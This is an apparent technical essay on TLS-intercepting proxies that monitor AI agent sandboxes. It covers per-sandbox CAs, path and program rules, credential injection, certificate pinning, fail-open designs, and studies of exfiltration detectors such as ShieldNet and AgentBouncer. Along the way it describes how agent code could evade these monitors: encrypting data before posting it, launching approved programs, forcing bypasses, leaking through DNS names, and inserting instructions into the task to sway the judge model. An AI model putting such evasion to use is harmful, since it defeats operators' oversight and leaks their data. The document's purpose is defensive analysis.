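A blocked connection can leave a shorter record than a permitted one. In an example from NVIDIA, a permitted `curl` command produces one log line with the program, host and port, and a second with the method and full URL. NVIDIA's *Observability Overview* shows only the first kind of line when OpenShell refuses a connection to `github.com`. OpenShell refuses the connection before the TLS handshake, so the program never sends its request and there is no URL to record. Other proxies appear to decrypt the request before refusing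 it. A sample log from Docker, for a command it has since replaced, shows a denied `GET` request with its full URL. An operator investigating what an agent was trying to do would prefer the longer record. To produce it, the proxy must accept the client's connection and read the request, but it need not forward any of it.

### HTTP/2, WebSockets and QUIC

To read a request, the proxy must also parse the protocol inside the encryption. In HTTP/1.1, a connection carries one request after another as text. HTTP/2 mixes parts of many requests on a single connection, in a binary format with compressed headers, so the proxy has to reassemble each request before applying its rules to it. mitmproxy's *Introduction* lists HTTP/1, HTTP/2 and WebSockets as supported.

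The proxy also needs to check the hostname in each request. A browser may reuse an HTTP/2 connection for a second hostname if the certificate covers both, and malicious code can put a permitted name in the SNI and a different one in the request. OpenShell's proxy requires the host in every HTTP request it reads to match the destination it approved. A filter that doesn't decrypt traffic cannot make this comparison, which is why AWS warned its customers about manipulated headers.

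A WebSocket connection begins as an ordinary `GET` request and then becomes a two-way channel for messages that have no method or path of their own. A URL log would contain one line for the connection, even if the agent sent messages for an hour. If the operator marks the destination as a WebSocket service, OpenShell can inspect the opening request and the text messages the client sends.

GraphQL, a query language that many web services use, causes a similar problem within ordinary HTTP. Reading a list of issues and deleting a repository may both be `POST` requests to the same URL that differ only in the body. NVIDIA therefore offers rules based on the operation's type and name and the fields it requests. For such services, a proxy that logs only URLs gives its operator little more information than a hostname filter does.

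HTTP/3, the newest version of HTTP, runs over QUIC, a transport protocol that has TLS built in. QUIC uses UDP, so a rule that redirects TCP port 443 doesn't affect it, and a browser could fetch a page over HTTP/3 without going through the proxy. Freestyle rejects UDP traffic to port 443, so clients fall back to HTTPS over TCP, which the proxy can read.

Vendors of corporate proxies and firewalls give similar advice. Zscaler's *Managing the QUIC Protocol* recommends blocking QUIC because the company's inspection depends on TCP. Broadcom's *Edge SWG support for "QUIC" protocol and "HTTP/3 or H3"* says the company's appliance does not fully support QUIC interception and explains how to block the protocol. Cisco's *How to Block QUIC Traffic* says Chrome loses no functionality when it falls back to TCP. Blocking QUIC therefore has little downside, and many sandboxes need no special rule for it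 because they drop all UDP.

An intercepting proxy can read as much from QUIC as from TLS over TCP, as long as its software supports QUIC. Cloudflare's Gateway, a filtering service for companies, can inspect HTTP/3 traffic from Firefox, Edge and `curl` once an administrator turns on its UDP proxy and TLS decryption. Chrome falls back to HTTP/2 when the UDP proxy is on, and its HTTP/3 traffic bypasses inspection when the UDP proxy is off. *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (2026) describes a proxy on the user's own computer that intercepts TLS to read the HTTP request and the response headers. A proxy elsewhere on the network that doesn't intercept TLS would see only encrypted QUIC packets.

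### Cloudflare: one CA per sandbox

In April 2026, Cloudflare announced TLS interception for the sandboxes it rents out for agents. The proxy is transparent in the sense used here. According to Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes*, each sandbox gets its own temporary CA, and the private key stays in a helper process outside the sandbox. Using a separate CA for each sandbox also limits the damage if somebody obtains a key.

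Customers write their rules as short JavaScript functions, which run on the same machine as the sandbox and receive each request's method, URL, headers and body. One example in Cloudflare's guide refuses every request except `GET`. That would be a poor policy for a coding agent, because it would break `git clone` over HTTPS, which normally uses `POST` to fetch the code, and a `GET` request could still leak a secret in its query. A function that checks the account name in the path would suit the bug-fixing task better.

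Cloudflare filters requests by hostname before it runs the functions. It checks a list of denied hosts, then a list of allowed hosts if the customer has set one. A new sandbox has open internet access, so a request goes out if it matches no list and no function.

Rules can change while the agent is working. Cloudflare's example allows `github.com` and `npmjs.org` while the sandbox installs packages, and then blocks all web traffic. That schedule works for the package download (a) but not for the push (b), which comes at the end of the task.

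The functions receive only traffic on ports 80 and 443. If the customer turns off general internet access, Cloudflare blocks all other traffic except DNS queries, which can go only to Cloudflare's own servers. Cloudflare says this restriction prevents exfiltration through arbitrary DNS servers. An agent could still send data out in the names it looks up, unless the resolver also filters names.

Only the sandbox product intercepts TLS by default. In Cloudflare's general container service, customers have to turn interception on and make their own software trust the CA.

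### OpenShell: rules for paths and programs

OpenShell also creates a temporary CA for each sandbox. Its proxy checks the first bytes of every connection, on any port, and decrypts the connection if those bytes are a TLS ClientHello. An operator can exempt a destination from decryption, for instance when the server requires the client's own certificate.

The rules match on both the destination and the program that opened the connection. The examples in NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* let `pip` reach the Python package registry and let `curl` make `GET` requests to one path, with limits on the query's values. An operator could write a similar policy for `code.example` that allows `git` only the two requests in an ordinary push over HTTPS, a `GET` to `/acme/billing/info/refs` and a `POST` to `/acme/billing/git-receive-pack`. The post to `/zed/notes/issues` would match no rule.

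OpenShell would block that post only if the operator had turned on enforcement. By default, the proxy logs requests that break the path rules but still forwards them, so the operator would have a record of the leak but would not have prevented it. NVIDIA recommends starting this way and switching to enforcement once the logs show that the rules fit the agent's work. Under enforcement, a program that breaks the rules receives a 403 error with an explanation. If a destination has no path rules, the proxy allows any method and path but still decrypts the traffic.

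The rule about programs helps against the malicious dependency described earlier, which opens its own connection while the agent runs the test suite. If only `git` may contact `code.example`, OpenShell refuses the dependency's connection, whatever the URL. To prevent code from replacing `git` with something else, OpenShell records a fingerprint of the program file when it first sees the program and refuses connections if the fingerprint changes.

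The dependency could get around this protection by starting `git` itself. A policy can also approve a program based on which program launched it, so an operator who lists the agent's own executable may approve everything the agent runs, leaving the path rules as the only limit.

### Credentials the agent never holds

A proxy that can read a request can also change it. Several products use this ability to keep passwords and access tokens out of the sandbox, and some decrypt traffic mainly for this purpose. An operator of such a proxy may therefore never have looked at the URLs in its logs.

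The sandbox holds a placeholder instead of the real key. In Nous Research's version, the agent's software reads the placeholder from the usual environment variable and puts it in the `Authorization` header. The proxy decrypts the request, replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request to the model provider. If a prompt injection makes the agent send its environment variables to an attacker, the attacker gets a string that works only through that proxy.

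Some programs need a placeholder credential to start. GitHub's command-line tool won't run without a token, so devsandbox suggests giving it a dummy one and having the proxy overwrite it. With Cloudflare's functions, the program can leave out the credential.

This protects the key, but the agent can still use the key's access through any request the proxy will authenticate. If the proxy adds the owner's token to every request sent to `code.example`, it will also authenticate the agent's post to the stranger's repository. devsandbox matches credentials to requests by hostname alone. NVIDIA lets operators limit a credential to certain paths as well, which would leave that post without a valid token.

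The method also fails when the client uses the secret in a calculation instead of sending it. Requests to AWS carry a signature that the client computes from the request and its secret key, so the headers contain no key to replace. Google's Vertex AI has a similar problem, because the client uses a key file to obtain its own temporary token. iron-proxy covers neither case, so any such credentials in the sandbox are real. Nous Research shows a warning when they are present but still lets the proxy start.

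## Certificate pinning and other reasons why interception fails

Interception works only if the program in the sandbox accepts a certificate that the proxy has just made. A program that uses certificate pinning rejects that certificate because it accepts only certificates or keys that its developers fixed in advance, whatever its trust store contains.

In the sequence described earlier, the proxy's certificate for `code.example` passes the ordinary check. A program with pins for `code.example` also checks whether any key in the certificate chain is on its own list, and ends the connection because none is. OWASP's *Certificate and Public Key Pinning*, a guide from a software security non-profit, describes the same conflict on corporate networks, where the name on the copied certificate matches but the public key does not. The program normally checks its pins before it sends any HTTP, so the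 proxy gets the hostname from the SNI but never the URL.

Pinning exists to stop impersonation by someone who has obtained a certificate from a trusted CA. In 2011, attackers used a compromised CA, DigiNotar, to issue certificates for Google's services (Google, 2023). An intercepting proxy also impersonates servers through a CA that the client trusts, so a simple pin check rejects it even though it has the operator's permission.

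### Pinning a certificate, a key or a CA

The strictest kind of pin names one exact certificate. It stops working when the site renews that certificate, even if nothing else has changed.

*Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP* (Evans et al., 2015) specified pins for public keys instead of certificates, so that a site could renew its certificate with the same key and its pins would stay valid. Each pin is a short fingerprint of a public key, computed with the SHA-256 hash function. A site that lost its only pinned key would lock out its visitors, so the standard also required a backup pin for a key not yet in use.

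A program can also pin the key of the CA that issues the site's certificates. The site can then change its own key as long as it stays with that CA. This is weaker than pinning the site's own key, because anyone who can trick the CA into issuing them a certificate for the site passes the check. Chrome has a built-in list of sites and the CAs it expects for each.

An ordinary intercepting proxy fails all of these checks, since its certificate, its key and its CA are all different from the real ones.

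Google calls pinning brittle and rarely worth the risk, because an out-of-date list of pins can permanently lock users out. It makes an exception for sensitive communication where one organisation runs both the client and the server, and gives browsers, automatic updaters and package managers as examples.

### Pinning by HTTP header, and the exemption in browsers

Websites could once set pins themselves. Evans et al. specified an HTTP header in which a site listed its keys and how long browsers should remember them. According to Can I use's *HTTP Public Key Pinning*, Chrome supported the header in versions 38 to 71 and Firefox in versions 35 to 71, but Safari and Edge never did.

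Medley writes in *Deprecations and removals in Chrome 72* that Chrome removed HPKP because very few sites used it and it created risks of denial of service and hostile pinning. In hostile pinning, somebody who briefly controls a site sets pins for keys that only they hold, and returning visitors' browsers then reject the real site until the pins expire. A commenter on Mozilla's bug tracker, in the thread *consider removal of HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP)*, objected that nobody had seen this attack in practice. Firefox still turned the header off in version 72.

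Chrome kept the pins built into the browser. Palmer (2017), in *Intent To Deprecate And Remove*, had planned to remove those later as well, but Google extended their enforcement to Android in Chrome 106, released in September 2022.

These built-in pins rarely stop an operator from inspecting traffic. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, explains that the browser skips the pin check when the certificate chain ends at a CA that the user or an administrator installed. Firefox does the same by default, according to Mozilla's *SecurityEngineering/Public Key Pinning*, but it also has a strict setting that always enforces pins. According to a message in the IETF mailing-list thread *Key pinning should clarify status of pin validation with private trust anchors*, the reason is that anyone with enough privilege to install a CA could also disable pinning.

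One user objected to the exemption in a bug report to Mozilla, complaining that installing a private CA for a few internal sites had removed their pin protection on the rest of the web. Operators who inspect agents' traffic want this behaviour. With the CA installed and the default settings, a proxy can read what an agent does in Chrome or Firefox, even on Google's own sites. Native programs that pin their own keys usually have no such exemption, and *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* concludes that its proxy has to exclude them from interception.

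### Failures that resemble pinning

Many certificate errors behind a proxy have causes other than pinning. For example, the program may have a private trust store that lacks the proxy's CA. This looks like pinning from the proxy's side, because either way the program breaks off the handshake or drops the connection before sending a request. The operator can check by adding the CA to the program's trust store. If the connection then works, the program was not pinning.

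Containers often have private trust stores. In the forum thread *Docker MCP Toolkit inside Docker Sandbox*, a user whose agent can already search the web from a sandbox asks how to make the containers trust the certificate of the proxy that controls outbound traffic. The sandbox trusts the proxy's CA, but a container started inside it has its own files, including its own list of CAs.

Mutual TLS blocks interception for a different reason. In ordinary TLS, only the server proves its identity. Mutual TLS also requires the client to present a certificate and sign the handshake with the matching private key. The proxy can't pass that signature on to the server, because it covers the client's handshake with the proxy, and the proxy's handshake with the server is separate. The proxy needs its own client certificate and key, or a copy of the client's. The resulting error can look much like the others.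 For example, Anthropic describes corporate gateways that refuse an old client certificate by resetting the connection or rejecting the TLS handshake.

Encryption inside the HTTP body causes no error, so it is easier to miss. In connection (c) of the bug-fixing example, the agent could encrypt the billing code with an ordinary command-line tool before posting it to the stranger's repository. The proxy would still log the URL, method and size, but the body would be unreadable. devsandbox can block requests that contain a known secret or match a text pattern, but neither check would find anything in properly encrypted data. Legitimate software such as password managers and backup tools also encrypts data before sending it, so an unreadable body is only weak evidence that the agent is leaking something.

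| Cause | What happens | What the proxy can read | Cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning | The program rejects the proxy's certificate | Hostname | A setting that removes the pin, if the program has one |
| Private trust store | The program rejects the proxy's certificate | Hostname | Add the CA to the program's own list |
| Mutual TLS | The server rejects the proxy | Hostname; sometimes the URL, if the program has already sent its request | Give the proxy a client certificate and key |
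| Encrypted body | The request succeeds | URL, method, headers, size | None at the proxy |

### How common these failures are in agents' software

Measurements of pinning come mostly from consumer apps, and they vary widely. *What's on Your Mind?* (2026) captured the traffic of 20 mental health apps on an Android phone between 31 July and 5 August 2026. The researchers used a tool that rewrites an app to trust their CA and removes common forms of pinning. They could decrypt traffic from 8 apps, but for the other 12 they got only hostnames from the SNI and DNS. These results don't show how many apps pinned, because some of the 8 may have done so before the tool changed them, and decryption may have failed for some of the 12 for another reason, such as a check that stops a modified app from running.

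*AVP-Inspect* (2026), by contrast, found no sign of pinning in the apps it tested on Apple's Vision Pro headset. Its proxy decrypted requests to all 336 hosts that the apps contacted. Even when an app includes pinning code, interception may still succeed. *Okara* (2026) found improper or bypassable pinning in a non-trivial fraction of popular Android apps.

Comparable measurements of the command-line programs that agents mostly use are hard to find. The documentation suggests that the usual problem with these programs is private trust stores rather than pinning. The CA variables described earlier for Node.js, `requests` and `curl` would make little sense in programs that pinned their servers' keys, and Git has one too. Package managers do not appear to pin keys either. devsandbox's manual uses `npm install` as an example of a command to run through its proxy, which decrypts traffic by default,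 and Docker gives a sample policy for the npm, Python and Ruby package registries with a proxy that also decrypts by default. Google's remark about package managers is about where pinning is worthwhile, and is not evidence that `npm` or `pip` does it.

devsandbox lists "some cloud SDKs" among the software that pins certificates but doesn't say which SDKs, so an operator would have to test the ones the agents use. Mutual TLS seems to matter mainly inside companies. Claude Code has settings for a client certificate and key, which Anthropic says are for enterprise environments that require them.

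Coding agents also produce certificate errors. *Fixing AI Coding CLIs Behind a Corporate Firewall*, a trade blog post by Sean, describes Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI failing with messages such as "unable to get local issuer certificate" on networks where `curl` reaches the same address. In such cases, the agent is likely using a private trust store.

Anthropic has tried to make Claude Code accept company CAs without manual setup. On an older page, it told users to set the path to their company's CA file by hand. As of October 2026, Claude Code trusts a bundled list of CAs from Mozilla and the operating system's store by default. Copies installed through `npm` can read the system store only with Node.js 22.15 or later.

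A support note that Cisco published on 6 August 2026 shows that the problem persists. Claude Code's extension for Visual Studio Code rejected Cisco's inspection certificate even though the CA was in the machine's trust store. Setting `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS`, the Node.js variable for additional CAs, fixed it. Cisco says Node.js programs always need this setting, which conflicts with Anthropic's page. An older runtime might explain the difference, but Cisco doesn't give the version. Cisco also says that exempting `api.anthropic.com` from decryption had not helped. A working exemption would have shown the extension Anthropic's real certificate, so perhaps the exemption never took effect.

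The fix can also work in some sessions but not others. Claude Code runs its background agents under a single process that inherits its settings from whichever terminal started it. If a user sets the CA variable in one terminal but a different terminal started the process, the background agents don't get the variable. Anthropic recommends putting it in the settings file. Claude Code's status screen lists the path of the additional CA file but doesn't check that the file loaded, so the debug log is a better place to check.

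A request can still fail when the client trusts the proxy's certificate. Some inspection proxies mishandle compressed request bodies, so Anthropic provides a setting that turns compression off.

### Bypass, block, reconfigure or replace

When interception fails, the quickest fix is to add the destination to the proxy's bypass list. Docker's proxy accepts both hostnames and IP ranges on its list. For those destinations, the proxy can filter only by hostname, and the operator can't see the URL or the rest of the request. The proxy also can't insert credentials into traffic it doesn't decrypt, so the program needs a real key inside the sandbox.

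A bypass by hostname applies to every program that contacts the host. If the operator exempts `code.example` to keep one pinned tool working, the proxy also stops reading what `git` and `curl` send there, including the post to the stranger's repository. The devsandbox manual suggests a broader bypass, turning off decryption entirely for sessions with pinned tools. An operator who has to do this could run the pinned tool in a separate sandbox and keep decryption on for the rest.

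When interception fails, the operator can block the service by leaving the connection broken. The operator then learns the hostname and that the program tried to connect, but not what it would have requested. No request goes out uninspected, but the agent loses the service, so blocking suits telemetry better than a package registry.

Operators can reconfigure the client without losing visibility. If the client has a private trust store, they can add the proxy's CA to it. For mutual TLS, they can give the client's key to the proxy if the proxy supports that. Pins are harder to deal with because a program may have no setting to remove them.

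The operator can replace a pinned client, for instance by calling the service's web API with `curl`, whose requests the proxy can read as usual. The operator could also modify the original program to remove its pins, but *mopri* (2026), which describes a system for analysing mobile apps, warns that taking an app apart and reassembling it without its pins can make it unstable. The operator would also have to repeat the work after each update. Some methods leave the pinning intact and read the traffic on the machine itself.

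### Failing open and failing closed

A control fails open if traffic gets through when the control stops working, and fails closed if the traffic stops. Nous Research's proxy can be set to do either. By default, the software doesn't start a sandbox if the operator has enabled the proxy but it isn't running. If the operator changes one setting, the software logs a warning and starts the sandbox anyway, with a direct internet connection and the real credentials inside. The agent keeps working, so somebody has to notice the warning to learn that the traffic isn't being inspected.

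Pins can also fail open. Chrome stops enforcing its own pins once they are more than ten weeks out of date, because locking users out seemed riskier than leaving the pins unenforced.

If a proxy automatically stops inspecting a host's traffic after a certificate error, programs that pin certificates keep working, but code in the sandbox can turn off inspection for any host by rejecting the proxy's certificate and trying again. For agents, it is safer to block the connection unless a person has approved adding the host to the bypass list.

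### What the proxy reads of 1,000 connections

The following figures are invented. Over a week, a group of coding agents attempts 1,000 TLS connections to permitted hosts. The proxy decrypts 900 and forwards 60 to hosts on the bypass list. The remaining 40 fail: 30 because a program lacks the proxy's CA, 8 because of certificate pinning, and 2 because a server requires a client certificate. The table compares four ways of handling those 40.

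| Response to the 40 refusals | Decrypted | Bypassed | Refused | Readable URL, as a share of completed connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them | 900 | 60 | 40 | 93.8% |
| Bypass all 40 | 900 | 100 | 0 | 90.0% |
| Add the CA for 30, bypass 10 | 930 | 70 | 0 | 93.0% |
| Add the CA for 30, block 10 | 930 | 60 | 10 | 93.9% |

Bypassing every connection that fails removes the errors, but it raises the number of unread connections from 60 to 100. Adding the CA would have fixed 30 of those extra 40 without a bypass. The percentage alone is a poor guide because it excludes refused connections, so leaving 40 connections broken gives a better figure than repairing them all. An operator should report all three counts and break down the refusals by program and host, since a single program that retries every few minutes could account for all 40.

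The share of connections that a proxy decrypts can differ from the share of data it decrypts. If the 900 decrypted connections carried 300 megabytes out of the sandbox and the 60 bypassed ones carried 200, the proxy decrypted only 60% of the outgoing data. If 20 of the 900 had encrypted bodies, the operator could read the URLs for all 900 but the content of at most 880.

### When the operator owns the sandbox

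Pinning probably matters less for agents than the phone measurements suggest. A phone app's developer decides whether it pins, and an outside researcher has to work around that decision. A sandbox operator chooses the installed software, so they can put the CA in every trust store and leave out programs that pin. As with the browser exemption, the reasoning is that whoever controls the machine can usually change what its programs trust.

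But the operator controls only what the sandbox contains at the start, so interception can fail later even if the operator tested every original program. An agent that can download packages can install a program that pins certificates or uses a private trust store, and it can write one itself in a few lines of code. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that agents often need to build images and run containers, so Docker's sandboxes include a separate Docker Engine. Each new container may need the CA installed again.

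This weakens the argument about reliability, but it weakens the argument about security much less. If the proxy fails closed, a newly installed program that accepts only its pinned certificates can't send its request, and little more than the hostname in its handshake gets out. Pinning gives an attacker no way past the proxy unless the attacker persuades the operator to add the destination to the bypass list. An attacker would do better to accept the proxy's certificate and encrypt the stolen data before sending it, which the operator's control over trust stores doesn't prevent.

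## Data exfiltration: does seeing the URL help to catch it?

The main security argument for intercepting an agent's traffic is that it helps to catch data exfiltration. The argument has three premises:

- Harmful and harmless connections look alike by address and port.
- The URL and the content of the request tell them apart.
- A monitor can judge the request in time.

Any one of these premises could be false. If addresses and ports were enough to catch exfiltration, decryption would be unnecessary. If a harmful request had an ordinary URL and ordinary content, decrypting it wouldn't help. And if the monitor flagged the request only after the data had left, the operator would have a record of the leak but would not have stopped it.

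### How much an operator can tell without decrypting

For ordinary HTTPS traffic, the premise about addresses and ports holds, as connections (a) to (d) in the bug-fixing example show, but attacks that use other protocols can be easier to spot. ShieldNet, a research system from April 2026, detects malicious tools by the network traffic they cause. The research covers 29 attack techniques, of which six involve getting data out and many of the rest involve scanning or contacting machines on the internal network. In one example, a user asks for the time in India. The tool answers correctly, but it also copies the configuration of an internal device by sending dozens of requests to port 161 over SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment. A port-level rule would have blocked those requests. GPT-4.1, given the decrypted traffic from the same run, classified it as harmless, and its answer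 covered only the conversation about the time.

An operator who doesn't decrypt traffic can usually also read the hostname, which is enough to distinguish the telemetry upload (d) from the package download (a). *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) lists studies that used packet sizes and timing in encrypted traffic to identify the agent, the model or the topic of a conversation. Interception is therefore justified only if the URL improves detection beyond what the hostname allows, not just beyond what the address and port allow. Few experiments test this directly.

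### ShieldNet: detecting malicious tools by their traffic

ShieldNet targets the kind of malicious tool described earlier, which does its advertised job and also something harmful. To get enough examples, the developers had a coding agent insert attack scripts into the code of tools from existing MCP servers, leaving the tools' descriptions and outputs unchanged. They then captured the traffic while an agent called the tools during ordinary-looking tasks.

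The system uses a proxy to decrypt the traffic. An extractor then turns the packets into a list of short events, such as an HTTP request with its method, URL and some of its content. A small language model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on about 6,000 samples, classifies the list as harmless or as one of the attack techniques.

ShieldNet caught almost all the malicious tools and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the harmless ones. Its false positive rate was 2.6% on 17 categories of MCP server that the developers had left out of the training data. It added about 21% to the time of a normal interaction. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 missed nearly every attack when they saw only the tools' inputs and outputs. This is strong evidence for watching what a tool does on the network, though the developers had built the attacks to leave no sign in the tools' outputs.

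The developers also ran ShieldNet without decryption. It still caught nearly all the attacks, but its false positive rate rose from 0.022 to 0.896, so it flagged about nine out of ten harmless tools. According to the developers, the model often misclassified harmless encrypted traffic as exfiltration.

This result supports decryption, but it doesn't show how much the URL alone helps. With decryption, the model could read URLs, headers and message text, including the user's request and the names of the available tools. Without it, the model could read none of these. The result also doesn't show how much a model could learn from encrypted traffic if it were trained for that purpose. If the developers trained ShieldNet on decrypted events and then withheld them in the test, part of the increase in false positives came from giving the model unfamiliar input.

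In another test, the developers removed the event extractor as well and gave the model raw packets. The false positive rate fell to 0.386, but the model now missed more than a quarter of the attacks. The packet lists were too long for the model, so the developers had to cut them short.

### Why the F1 score hardly changed

The developers' headline measure is F1, which combines two others. Precision is the share of flagged tools that really are malicious. Recall is the share of malicious tools that the detector flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

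F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ShieldNet's F1 score, which is 1 only when precision and recall are both 1, was 0.998 with decryption and 0.977 without. Judged by these scores alone, decryption makes little difference.

The scores are so close because almost every tool in the test set is malicious. The developers report more than 10,000 malicious tools in one place and more than 20,000 in another, against 1,105 harmless ones. The result for Safe-NID, an intrusion detector they tested for comparison, supports the higher figure. It flagged every harmless tool and had an F1 of 0.974. If it also flagged every malicious tool, its recall was 1 and its precision equalled the malicious share of the test set, which works out to about 95%.

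A program that flags everything therefore scores 0.974 on this test, and ShieldNet without decryption scores 0.977. GPT-4.1 scored only 0.908 when it read the decrypted traffic, but it cleared about two thirds of the harmless tools, so it would have been far more useful in practice than a program that flags everything.

In a real company, most tools are harmless. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 tools are malicious, and that ShieldNet's error rates stay the same:

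| | With decryption | Without decryption |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious tools flagged, of 100 | about 100 | about 100 |
| Harmless tools flagged, of 9,900 | about 218 | about 8,870 |
| Precision | about 31% | about 1% |

With decryption, about one in three of ShieldNet's alarms is real. That is good enough if someone has time to investigate each alarm, but not for deleting tools automatically. Without decryption, a flagged tool is barely more likely to be malicious than one picked at random, so the alarms are almost no use.

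Precision depends heavily on the assumption that 1% of tools are malicious. If only one tool in a thousand were malicious, precision with decryption would fall to about 4%. Precision also depends on whether it is measured per tool or per capture. ShieldNet flags a tool if any of its captured runs looks malicious, so a tool with many runs has many chances to cause a false alarm. For single captures, the false positive rate was 0.8%, which gives a precision of about 56% if 1% of captures are malicious.

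### The marker packet

To confirm that each attack had run, the developers made every attack script also send a harmless marker, such as an ICMP echo request (the packet that `ping` sends). They kept a malicious run only if the marker appeared in the captured traffic. If the marker stayed in the data that ShieldNet read, the model could have scored well by learning to spot the marker instead of the attack.

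The marker appears to have stayed in the trace that the developers published for the SNMP attack, which contains an ICMP echo request and a reply just after the long series of SNMP requests. The marker would give a detector trained on such traces an advantage that it wouldn't have against a real attacker.

Two results suggest that ShieldNet did not rely on the marker alone. First, without decryption, it flagged nine out of ten harmless tools. TLS does not encrypt ICMP packets, so the marker would have been just as visible, and a model that simply treated a ping as a sign of attack should have kept clearing those tools. Second, ShieldNet identified most of the individual techniques correctly, which it could not have done from a marker that all the attacks shared. Still, the near-perfect recall is best read as an upper limit until somebody repeats the test without the markers.

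### AgentBouncer: a verdict on each request

ShieldNet classifies a stretch of traffic, while AgentBouncer, Joos and Pradel's system for software-engineering agents, decides whether to allow each request before it goes out.

At the operating-system level, AgentBouncer intercepts every attempt to open a connection and allows connections only to the machine itself and the proxy. The proxy then decrypts each HTTPS request and submits the method, URL and body for a decision. AgentBouncer applies prewritten rules to routine requests and reuses earlier decisions for repeated ones. For the rest, a language model uses the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for the call to judge whether the request is safe and whether the task needs it. The model must be more confident that a request is safe when the task's need for it is less obvious.

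With AgentBouncer running, 36 of the 340 attacks succeeded (10.59%), compared with 338 without any defence. In runs without an attack, the agent solved 72.94% of its tasks with AgentBouncer, compared with 71.47% when unsupervised. The average run took 108 seconds instead of 60 and cost about a third of a cent more.

These totals are weak evidence about the value of seeing URLs, because AgentBouncer applies the same procedure to files and programs, and most of the attacks don't use the network. A more relevant result comes from 100 attacks that do, on which Joos and Pradel compared AgentBouncer with AgentSentinel. AgentSentinel is an earlier system whose language model sees that a program has opened a connection but can't see the URL or the body. It judged the connection to the attacker safe in 32 of the 100 attacks, while AgentBouncer did so in 2. Both systems used GPT-5.6 Luna, so a better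 model doesn't explain the difference.

But the two systems differ in other ways:

- AgentSentinel reviews events after they happen and then kills the process responsible. AgentBouncer holds the request until it has decided.
- AgentSentinel sometimes judges an event against an outdated tool call. This caused 29 of its 36 false positives in runs without an attack, and it may have affected its verdicts on attacks too.
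- AgentBouncer's model has its own instructions, which ask about necessity as well as safety.

The 32 errors are wrong verdicts, not successful attacks, so AgentSentinel's lateness can't explain them. The outdated context and the different instructions could explain some. Joos and Pradel attribute the errors to the missing URL and body, which is plausible, but they did not run AgentBouncer without those two fields to measure how much the fields contribute.

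It is also unclear how often the hostname alone would have been enough to catch the attack. In one of the exfiltration attacks, a program reads a system configuration file and posts its content to `sync.telemetry-collect.net`. AgentBouncer refused the post every time, on the grounds that it sent a security configuration to an unrelated telemetry host. The content clearly contributed to that decision, but an allowlist of hostnames would have blocked the post whatever it contained. Some of the 100 attacks also open a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the machine. If that connection uses raw TCP, it has no URL to inspect.

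Giving the judging model more text also gives attackers more ways to manipulate it. AgentBouncer hides tool output from the model, but the model still reads the user's task, where an attacker may have inserted instructions. Attacks that altered the task succeeded in 14.12% of cases, and the other attacks in 7.06%. Most of the successful attacks involved actions that were not clearly harmful in themselves, such as reading a file that might be sensitive.

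### Decrypted traffic without suitable rules

ShieldNet and AgentBouncer each include a detector designed for agents, but many companies would instead send the decrypted traffic to the intrusion detection software they already have. In *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, Sohail (2026) tested two such programs on MCP traffic.

Sohail generated eleven traffic patterns, including human browsing, routine automation, imitations of malware and several kinds of MCP use. Each ran five times for 60 seconds under three conditions: encrypted, decrypted by a proxy, and unencrypted from the start. In the encrypted condition, the TLS handshake showed that the client was a program, not a browser. Decryption exposed the MCP messages, including method names and the arguments to each tool, such as terminal commands, database queries and file paths.

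The first detection program, Suricata, compares traffic with signatures of known attacks. With 44,236 rules active, it raised no alert worth acting on in any condition. The only alerts came from unencrypted traffic, and Sohail traced them to a header that the traffic generator had left out.

Decryption let Suricata read the tool calls, but none of its rules described a suspicious call. An intercepting proxy connected to a standard rule set is therefore unlikely to detect much about an agent. Sohail suggests writing rules that follow the structure of MCP messages and look for unusual arguments or too many remote commands.

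The study can't show that Suricata would miss a real theft, because it didn't include one. A generator produced the requests, and a mock server returned responses of random size. Suricata was right not to raise alerts on most of this traffic. Sohail's inference that a harmful call would also pass unnoticed is untested but reasonable, since the rules contain nothing about MCP.

The results for the second program, RITA, are weaker still. RITA looks for malware that contacts its controller at regular intervals, and scores each pair of machines from 0 to 1. It gave every traffic pattern a score of 0, including the two imitations of malware, which were the positive control and should have set off a working detector. The imitations scored 0 because a 60-second run produced fewer than 12 connection records, and RITA reports 0 when it has too few records to calculate a score. Sohail attributes the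 zeros for MCP traffic to irregular pauses while a model is processing, but those runs were just as short, so the lack of records may explain some of those zeros too. Settling this would require longer runs, with malware that RITA has been shown to detect.

### When the URL is the same for every call

A URL is useful evidence when it contains the important facts, as in the bug-fixing example, where the hosting site's URL includes the account name. Many services that agents use leave such facts out of the URL.

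MCP is the clearest case where, as with GraphQL, a log of URLs adds almost nothing to a log of hostnames. A client normally sends all its calls to one address on the server, which usually ends in `/mcp`. The tool's name and arguments are in the request body, so listing the available tools, reading a calendar entry and emailing a file to a stranger can all appear in the log as a `POST` to that address.

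The URL may not identify the traffic as MCP, since a server can use any path. According to Cloudflare's *MCP protocol detection and AI Security dashboard* (2026), the company's filtering service recognises MCP requests by their headers and content. An administrator can then block all MCP traffic that doesn't come through an approved portal. This controls the route calls take but doesn't show whether a particular call is harmful.

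Gateways for language models have a similar effect. Help Net Security's *Fastly gives enterprises real-time control over AI models and agents* (2026) describes a product that routes calls to several model providers through a single endpoint, with the caller using a virtual key instead of the provider's real one. A monitor between the agent and the gateway would see the same address whichever provider receives the prompt. The gateway's own records would be a better source for identifying the provider.

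A service may identify the account only by the access token in a header, so two customers can upload documents to the same URL. An agent that has obtained an attacker's token could then send data to the attacker's account without changing the URL. A proxy that inserts credentials can prevent this if it replaces any token in the request with the owner's, so that every upload goes to the owner's account.

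The table compares these designs. It assumes that the proxy decrypts the whole request.

| Request | What the URL shows | Where the rest is |
|---|---|---|
| Post to `code.example/zed/notes/issues` | The account and repository | Body: the text of the post |
| MCP tool call | The server | Body: the tool and its arguments |
| Model call through a shared gateway | The gateway | Key, headers or body: the provider and model |
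| Upload to a service that goes by token | The service and the kind of request | Header: the account; body: the file |

An agent can send data out through any permitted service where an outsider can receive it. A monitor can detect this from the URL only if the URL identifies the recipient.

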